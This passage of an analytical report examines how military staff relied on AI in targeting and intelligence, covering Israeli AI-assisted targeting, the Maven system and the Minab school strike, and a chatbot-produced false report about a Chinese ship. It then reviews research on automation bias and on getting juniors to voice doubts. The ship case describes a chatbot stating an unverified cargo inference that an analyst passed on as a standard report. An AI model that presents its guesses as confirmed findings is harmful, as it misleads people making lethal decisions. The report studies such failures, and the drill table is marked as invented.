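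In an investigation published in December 2024, the Washington Post reported that the Israeli army had loosened its rules on how much human intelligence had to corroborate a machine's prediction. It also described a debate within the army's senior ranks about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether people were scrutinising it enough. The army denied that its use of AI endangered lives and said the tools made a human-led process more accurate.

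A looser corroboration rule affects whether reviewers speak up, as well as accuracy. If two separate pieces of human intelligence are required, a reviewer who finds only one can stop a target by pointing to the rule. If only one is required, the reviewer has to raise the same doubt as a personal objection, telling a superior that an officially sufficient file isn't good enough.

The account of rubber-stamping seems at odds with the algorithm aversion that Israeli personnel showed in the earlier experiment with a replica targeting system. This may be because people in an experiment judge each case on its merits, while reviewers in a war work under rules that already set how much risk to civilians is acceptable. The officers who spoke to +972 clearly had doubts by the time they gave interviews, but it is much less clear whether they voiced them to a superior during the events they described,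 and what happened if they did.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Most public knowledge of its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News, whose account other outlets repeated.

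The investigators' basic explanation is that the intelligence was out of date. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main US target database still listed it as one. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives the chronology. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database.

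The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, did not directly address these flaws when asked, but said in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

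The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the football pitch and the dividing walls had appeared. If both dates are right, the age of the images can't be the whole explanation, because even images that old might have shown a school. The military's images may have been less clear than the commercial ones, or nobody may have checked them closely for signs of a school.

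The 2019 analyst noticed an error and reported it in writing, as most training courses would teach. But the note was in a disconnected tool and reached nobody who was choosing targets. The analyst might have felt safe raising the matter and assumed that someone was dealing with it. If whoever maintained the target database had routinely acknowledged warnings, the analyst would have known whether this one had arrived and, if not, to try again.

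### Maven's part in the Iran war

The US military used the Maven Smart System throughout the opening campaign. According to War on the Rocks, the system helped to generate and prioritise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the language model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. These figures do not establish that the software proposed every target the military struck.

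The published accounts also do not establish that AI nominated the school. Gupta relays a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list and that Maven was used to suggest targets, rank them and supply coordinates. A former senior defence official warned the Post against concluding that Maven had picked the school, since the site had probably been on target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Maven could still have moved an old entry up the list, or just helped staff process it faster.

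The investigators reportedly criticised how people relied on the software. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account, in which some personnel at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school, and they struck it. If the account is accurate, this is a clear error of omission.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. This is a narrow defence, because a program can work as designed while its users depend on a check that it does not perform. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school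 strike*, a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. The addition suggests that Central Command's staff had been counting on a feature that did not yet exist, at least in that form. An on-screen notice reading "age of intelligence not checked" might have corrected them.

The new tools could also make the same mistake easier to repeat. Staff who know that software checks for outdated intelligence have more reason to stop checking for it themselves, and the software can only compare records it can access. A program connected only to the target database would have found nothing inconsistent about the school.

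Speed reduced the chance that someone would notice a mistake unaided. An order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing proposed target lists, including checking whether each target suited the operation's aims. Zee News reports that Maven helped to condense much of this work into minutes. War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work in parallel and Central Command reviewed targets before the war started.

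If analysts had spent five minutes checking a recent picture of each of 1,000 fixed sites, the work would have taken about 83 hours, or just over four hours each for a team of 20. A basic check was therefore feasible unless the order left less than an afternoon. It is unclear whether anyone made one. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

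Officials involved in the investigation said that nobody from a civilian-harm mitigation team had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had been cutting these teams since early 2025. A reviewer from one of them would not have needed unusual courage to ask what the building was now used for, because asking was part of the job. Without such a reviewer, someone with other duties had to raise the question.

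The official replies have been sparse and partly wrong. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran for the strike, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. Hindustan Times reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. When a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats CNN's report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review.

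In mid-October 2026 the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, but officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to the defence secretary had told some staff the report would not come out before the midterm elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by not declaring the work complete.

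### The Chinese ship

The most recent case is a near miss from the spring of 2026. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

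According to Ynetnews's summary of their account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

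Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, learned of the chatbot's role and called off the operation.

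Nobody has publicly established who asked for the second look or why. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake but cites no source, and the other accounts mention only officials. Keating says that CNN's report does not reveal how the error came to light. The second look could have come from a routine check before a dangerous operation, a commander's unease about boarding a Chinese vessel, or a call from someone in Hawaii who had read the original manifest. A commander who wanted to encourage such checks would need to know which it was to decide whether to make them a rule or to build a unit that listens to outsiders.

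Officials apparently questioned the intelligence before they discovered the AI's part in it. This suggests that they needed to check the evidence behind a finished report to stop the operation, but didn't need to distrust AI. The same habit would have caught a mistake that a tired analyst made without a chatbot.

Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That is plausible, since the analyst passed on an answer that somebody later found to be wrong. But outsiders don't know how accurate the chatbot usually was, what the analyst asked it, or whether the analyst checked the answer and misread the evidence.

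The Pentagon did not answer CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". CNN's sources, however, said that different organisations use different tools and that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI output before people act on it. One source said this false AI output was not the only one in the intelligence community. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI strategy is pushing such tools out to about three million personnel.

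### Labelling AI-produced intelligence

Because the analyst put the chatbot's finding into the usual format, it looked to readers like an ordinary intelligence report. They could question whether the ship really carried nuclear components, but did not know to ask whether a chatbot had made it up. Questioning is easier in the earlier water tanker example, because an analyst who sees a yellow box at least knows that software drew it.

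The format probably made matters worse. Military readers have learned to treat a standard report as the work of someone who gathered evidence, weighed it and stated how sure they were, so a guess that AI puts in that format can look like analysis that nobody has done. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out their uncertainty about where data came from, and that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origins.

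The obvious remedy is a label, but "AI-assisted" would be too broad. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, staff use AI only to tidy the wording of 800 and to draw a factual conclusion in 50. Readers will soon ignore a label that appears on all 850, much as crews learn to ignore frequent false alarms, but they can reasonably check each labelled report if only the 50 carry it. The ship report would have needed the label because the chatbot drew a conclusion about the cargo, not because it did the formatting.

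Placing the warning beside the claim it concerns would help even more. With a line such as "A chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest and signals intelligence; no analyst has confirmed it", readers would know what to check and who hasn't checked it. Doubts would also be socially easier to raise, because a captain could ask for confirmation of an inference already marked as unverified without suggesting that a colleague was careless.

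Labels depend on analysts' honesty, which psychological safety can encourage. An analyst who expects ridicule or punishment for using a chatbot will be tempted not to disclose it, particularly where the rules on permitted tools are unclear. If a command punished analysts for using AI rather than for failing to check its output, they could disclose less without using it any less. Automatic labelling would avoid this problem, but only for official tools, and CNN couldn't determine whether the analyst had used one.

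Record-keeping is another safeguard. The US National Archives advises agencies to keep records of AI use and results when they rely on them in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Such records would let an inspector reconstruct what the chatbot produced, but would not help an officer who reads the finished report while aircraft are taking off.

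Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, want more than labels. In a letter described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they asked for inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the ship, and argued that professional standards should ensure no distributed intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No standard can ensure that, since human analysts have never eliminated errors either. It would be more achievable to require that every important claim be traced to evidence a named person has checked, which would also catch human errors.

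Labelling would have helped little at Minab, where the wrong classification predated Maven. The record should have shown when someone last confirmed what the building was. A rule focused on AI could easily make old human errors like this one look trustworthy by comparison.

### Tempo, rank and the power to stop

The table sets out the four cases by the conditions that seem most likely to affect a challenge. Several entries rest on anonymous accounts.

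| Case | Time available | Whether AI's part was visible | Who had doubts | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 October | Months | No AI recommendation known | A Unit 8200 analyst; conscripts watching the border | Warn superiors, who rejected the warnings |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds per target, by one officer's account | Yes, to reviewers | Intelligence officers, and some senior ranks in internal debate | Reject a name; how often they did is unknown |
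| Minab | Years after the 2019 note; minutes for some later list work | Staff knew they were using Maven, but some misunderstood what it checked | An analyst of unknown rank | Record the change, in a tool that targeting staff did not see |
| Chinese ship | Unknown, but enough to prepare aircraft and a boarding party | Apparently not, until the second look | Unknown officials | Halt the operation, or persuade someone who could |

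More time did not reliably help. Israeli commanders had months to consider the Unit 8200 warning, and US targeting staff had years to find the note about the school, yet officials stopped the interception shortly before it began. Time helps only if someone with authority uses it to examine the doubtful point, which commanders who see a case as closed may not do, however long they have.

The power to stop an action seems to matter more, although four cases can't prove it. The officials who re-examined the ship report either had that power or could reach someone who did. The Israeli analyst could only try to persuade others, while the American analyst could only put things in writing. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of US missiles to be false and, without needing anyone's agreement, decided not to pass it on. He was right, but an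 officer with the same freedom could also have suppressed a real warning, which is why armed forces seldom let one doubter decide alone.

A milder power would be enough for most targets. A junior analyst could be allowed to pause a strike on a fixed target for up to a few hours until someone confirmed the target. The school had stood on the same spot for years, so there would have been time to check it.

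Rank is harder to assess. The known doubters before 7 October were junior and their seniors overruled them, which fits the theory of the authority gradient. But the rank of the 2019 analyst and of whoever questioned the ship report is unknown, and the debate over Lavender reached senior officers without clearly changing what reviewers did. The stakes may explain more than rank does. Boarding a Chinese ship was an extraordinary act that could have started a war, so people had strong reason to reread the file, whereas the school was one entry among more than 1,000. If people mainly recheck operations that frighten commanders, they will recheck few ordinary targets, even though these are far more numerous and create more opportunities for error.

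### What the leaks leave out

These incidents are much less well confirmed than the number of articles about them suggests. Almost every account of the ship repeats CNN, and most accounts of the Minab investigation repeat Bloomberg. CNN's four sources may also have learned of the incident from the same briefing, in which case they don't independently confirm it. Gulf News notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

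The sources also had reasons to speak. An official who opposed the cuts to civilian protection might emphasize those cuts, and one who approved targets at Central Command might prefer to discuss the software. Palantir has a commercial interest in blaming the data. These interests don't make the accounts false. The accounts agree that an old classification stayed in place despite clear signs of change, but they are less reliable on how much each cause contributed.

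Accounts of the ship case differ even on who wrote the false report. The senators attribute it to the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, while Ynetnews says that an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote it with information from that branch. Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying.

Leaks are especially poor evidence about what people left unsaid. Officials have described databases, deadlines and missing staff at Minab, but no account establishes whether anybody at Central Command looked at the site in February 2026, had doubts and didn't raise them. Maven's logs might show who opened the file and for how long, but investigators would have had to ask people about unspoken doubts. They did interview service members involved in the strike. If they asked about such doubts, the answers are in the report, which the Pentagon has yet to release.

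## Trials of training and team procedures

Leaks rarely reveal what people thought but did not say, whereas trainers can ask them right after an exercise with planted errors. Researchers have tested many ways of helping people notice errors, raise them and be listened to, mostly in hospitals, aircraft and laboratories. Trials of ways to help people notice errors have had mixed results. A leader's manner seems to have a large effect on whether juniors speak up, but there is much less evidence on how to get commanders to act on what they hear.

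### Letting trainees see the machine fail

The simplest training is a warning that the software makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether a warning is enough in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults.

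In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. At the next missed fault the rates were 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first miss. A targeting cell would do better to see its aid fail in training, since the first miss in a war could be a real launcher.

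Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students from its wrong advice. At the end of the test the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 74% of students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who had seen missed faults had learned to doubt the aid when it raised no alarm, but not when it gave a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults when no alarm was showing. A course for Maven analysts should therefore include both kinds of error, such as tankers wrongly marked with yellow boxes and launchers left unmarked.

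About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at everything they needed to prove the aid wrong. That is only three or four people, but it suggests that requiring analysts to open a second image won't always stop them from accepting a bad label.

Training with failures can also make people trust a machine too little. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures shape later behaviour more than good experience does. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Trainers who plant errors in a fifth of the recommendations should tell trainees the software's real error rate afterwards, or some will leave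 thinking it is wrong that often.

General lessons about AI offer limited protection against its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss there was about 28 points. The course may still have helped, since the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. But the results show that people can remain quite vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of the sort of training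 the *Political Declaration* calls for.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In the simplest version, users record their own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, some with forcing functions and others with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. Forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy mental effort, but people tended to like the more effective designs less. An armed force that chose its software based on analysts' preferences might well pick a less effective design.

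The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This is the more worrying result for armed forces, because targeting is more like deciding whether a person is dangerous than like choosing ingredients.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which is not a significant difference. Those using only conventional resources averaged 75%. But the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI scored about 87% by itself, so agreeing with it was usually a good idea. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether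 judging first helps people catch bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctors had influenced the AI. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its analysis still seemed anchored on those answers. An analyst who types "probable launcher" and then asks a language model for a second opinion may just get the same judgement back. Analysts should record their own judgement where the software can't read it.

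### Asking for reasons and counter-evidence

Explaining an AI's answer may not prevent overreliance, because people may accept the explanation as readily as the answer. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the earlier model of effort. A highlighted outline of a truck helps if the analyst can quickly compare it with a tanker, but three paragraphs of reasoning may not.

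In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical argument rather than a trial, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) of Delft University of Technology propose two other tools. They distinguish people who follow a machine without looking at contrary evidence from people who look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They consider the second fault worse, because a person who defers in this way no longer supplies the human judgement that justified putting them in the loop.

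The first tool Jovchevski and colleagues describe, a "reflection machine", shows the user questions about a recommendation, such as what else could explain it. The second is a "defeater", a signal that the recommendation may be wrong. An undercutting defeater challenges the data, such as a warning that a picture of a truck is three weeks old. A rebutting defeater supports a different answer, such as a note that the truck stopped at a well that morning. They prefer rebutting defeaters because these show the user the contrary evidence.

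They admit that these tools need time, that too many defeaters could overwhelm people, and that answering the questions could become another routine. They think unpredictable follow-up questions would make it harder to answer by rote. That may be true, but such questions also take longer. Thirty seconds of questioning on each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours of staff time, so a targeting cell could probably question recommendations this way only where a mistake would be especially serious or the evidence already conflicted.

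Intelligence services have long used a manual method for considering counter-evidence, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts list rival explanations and look for evidence against each. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those assigned to use it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. A prompt to consider counter-evidence is still worth testing, but professional analysts may not follow it.

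### Losing skill by practising with AI

People can catch a machine's mistakes only if they can do the task themselves. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, on the need to be able to critique what AI presents. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects users' own abilities.

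There is good reason to monitor whether people lose skills when they rely on AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Skilled professionals may be at risk too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

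However, people can also learn from AI. In *Tool and Trainer*'s (2025) cancer diagnosis experiment, people who had AI only during training later found 74.7% of the cases they were looking for, compared with 70.6% for people who had it only during the task. Trainees probably learn more by comparing their own answers with the AI's than by copying them. This suggests that analysts might benefit from practising with the yellow boxes hidden until they have given their own answer, and from working some shifts without any boxes.

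Skilled people can also be misled by wrong AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions had all been right in the first ten cases, and a military staff might similarly be impressed by a new system in its first week.

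### Crew resource management

Airlines developed crew resource management (CRM) after accidents in the 1970s in which crew members had recognised a danger but failed to get the captain to act. The courses teach crews to share information, question each other and divide up work. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008), a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

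The effect on accidents is much less certain. Salas, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Does CRM Training Work?*, reviewed 28 evaluations and could not establish whether the training made flying safer. Accidents are rare, and airlines changed their aircraft and procedures over the same years, so a real benefit would be hard to detect.

The military evidence is similar. In two evaluations of US naval aviators, Salas, Fowlkes and colleagues (1999) found that trained crews showed better teamwork than untrained ones. But Wiegmann and Shappell (1999), who examined naval aviation accidents from 1990 to 1996, found that poor crew coordination contributed to more than half of those with human causes, about the same share as before the Navy introduced its course. The course may still have helped, because the total number of accidents could have fallen while the share stayed the same. Even so, the finding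 is a reason not to expect a classroom course to fix a targeting cell. A cell would have more outcomes to measure than an airline does, since wrong labels are far more common than crashes.

CRM courses often teach graded phrases so that a junior person can become more insistent without improvising. TeamSTEPPS, a programme the US Department of Defense helped develop for medical teams, uses "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue". Everyone is meant to stop and listen when they hear the last phrase. An analyst who uses it is following a procedure, which is less personal than telling a major he or she is wrong.

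Trials of training people to speak up have had mixed results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists to challenge a doubtful decision twice before taking stronger action. The trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively in a simulation after the lesson than in one before it. But there was no control group, and the trainees may have guessed what the second simulation was about. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend or not attend a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation. The workshop made no significant difference. If people stay quiet because they expect nobody to listen, as many of the surveyed aircrew did, teaching them better wording won't help much.

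### What commanders can do

The leader's behaviour had a much larger effect in a trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014). They randomly assigned 55 medical students to a simulated operation with a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. When the surgeon made a mistake, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up in the encouraging condition and 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraging one. The trial had no neutral condition, so the gap combines the benefit of encouragement with the harm of discouragement. A commander who is already civil can expect a smaller gain. The students had also just met the surgeon, whereas a staff that has worked under a sarcastic colonel for a year may not believe a sudden invitation to speak up.

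The effect of inviting criticism may wear off. Coutifaris and Grant's field experiment randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had themselves received. A year later, only the sharing of criticism had improved psychological safety. When a leader asks for objections, team members can easily stay silent.

Military leaders are often told to speak last. In a related field experiment, Anderson and Balzer (1991) found that groups proposed more alternative solutions when their leader initially withheld an opinion. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, found in three studies that leaders who felt more powerful talked more, which reduced communication in their teams and led to worse results. This happened only when the leader held a formal position. None of these studies tested a military staff, but military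 rank is a formal position. Speaking last also takes almost no extra time. In a targeting cell, the major would have to wait for the analysts' reports before accepting the AI's recommendation, because accepting it can also reveal an opinion.

### Red teams and real dissenters

In a meta-analysis, Schwenk (1990) found that assigning a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who pretended to. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups' search for information was also less one-sided when members truly disagreed than when somebody pretended to.

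These were laboratory discussions, mostly of civilian problems, and direct tests of military red teams are scarce. Still, they suggest a change to the proposal for a red team in the Kabul strike cell. If analysts record a private judgement before they see the software's label, the head of the red team can find someone who actually doubts the target and ask them to help make the case. The analyst should be able to refuse, or to have the red team present the doubt anonymously. Otherwise analysts may learn to record whichever judgement will keep them out of the argument.

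A red team can't make the commander listen, but a rule that pauses a decision when certain doubts are raised can at least give people more time. In US Air Force training flights, any participant can halt an exercise by calling "knock it off". Hospitals have tested scheduled pauses, in which the surgical team goes through a checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world adopted a checklist. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a fall of only 0.71% to 0.65% across 101 Ontario hospitals, which could have been chance. Perhaps some Ontario teams ticked the boxes without really talking to each other. Neither study randomised the hospitals.

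A pause in targeting would need narrow triggers, such as two sensors that disagree or another unit that identifies the target differently. If every hunch stopped a strike, commanders would soon find ways around the rule. The person who ends the pause should also have to write down what resolved the doubt, because a pause won't prevent a mistake unless someone uses it to check.

### The US Air Force's DASH exercises

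DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) is a series of US Air Force experiments in which battle managers tackle simulated problems with and without AI recommendations. After the second sprint, in 2025, the Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. A Space Force general involved in the work said that not all of the options were completely viable.

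In the third sprint, according to the Air Force, 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's solutions, which took around 19 minutes. Given this gap, anyone who wants people to override the software more often has to explain why they would do better. But the 97% figure describes only the best software, and the announced results cover the quality of recommendations, not how often battle managers rejected sound ones or accepted unsound ones.

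Even when the error rate is very low, people still have errors to catch. If people produce ten options and 48% are viable, about five are bad. If software produces 30 times as many and 97% are viable, about nine of the 300 are bad, and they are much harder to find. This example combines figures from two sprints, so it is only a rough illustration. The Air Force could measure how well its crews find bad options by planting a few in the next sprint.

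### A drill with planted errors

The following illustrative exercise draws on these studies, but nobody is known to have run it in this form. Ten targeting cells, under their usual commanders, each review 60 vehicles in an afternoon. The software is right about 48, wrongly labels eight tankers as launchers, and draws no box around four launchers. The exercise includes both kinds of error because Bahner and colleagues found that practice with one did not carry over to the other.

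For each vehicle, analysts first write down what they see and how sure they are, then look at the software's output and make a second private entry. For a random half of the vehicles, a major accepts the software's output aloud before the analysts report. For the rest, the major speaks last. The commander, who doesn't know which outputs are wrong, then decides. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a similar two-step exercise, in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they could consult a chatbot.

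In a drill, rejecting an AI's output must be as quick as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If rejecting an output required a long form, the drill would partly measure people's reluctance to fill it in.

The results in the table are invented. The rates of noticing and of private false alarms roughly follow *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs.

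| | Major speaks last | Major accepts the output first |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that an analyst privately noticed | 27 | 26 |
| Errors that an analyst reported | 20 | 9 |
| Errors that the commander stopped | 16 | 6 |
| Typical time from output to warning | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Correct outputs that an analyst privately doubted | 24 of 240 | 24 of 240 |
| Correct outputs that an analyst challenged | 17 | 7 |

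Analysts noticed errors at the same low rate in both columns, so the major's early approval affected what they reported but not what they saw. If analysts had reported errors as readily in the second column as in the first, and the commander had still heeded two thirds of the warnings, the cells would have stopped about 13 errors instead of six. Better image training that raised the noticing rate by half would have stopped only about nine. These cells should therefore start by changing the major's habits, although different results could point to training instead.

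Timing matters because a warning after five minutes is useless if the missile is launched after four. False alarms also matter, because a cell can catch every planted error by objecting to everything. In the first column, 17 of the 37 challenges are mistaken. A commander may tolerate this when each challenge takes a minute to check.

One cell's results would be close to meaningless, because with 12 planted errors a rise from five noticed to seven could easily be luck. The example therefore pools ten cells. The private entries could also distort the results, since writing down a judgement first is itself a forcing function. Organisers could check for this by asking for the first entry on only half of the vehicles. An error rate of one in five is also unrealistic, and analysts who know that a drill contains errors will look harder than they do on an ordinary night. Spreading a few planted errors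 over several weeks of training would give more realistic results, though organisers should never plant them in live operations.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt argue in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023) that armed forces should keep testing the people who work with AI, as they already do with aircrew. That is sensible, but commanders should leave individual scores from a drill like this out of performance reports. Analysts would stop recording their private doubts if they thought those doubts could count against them.
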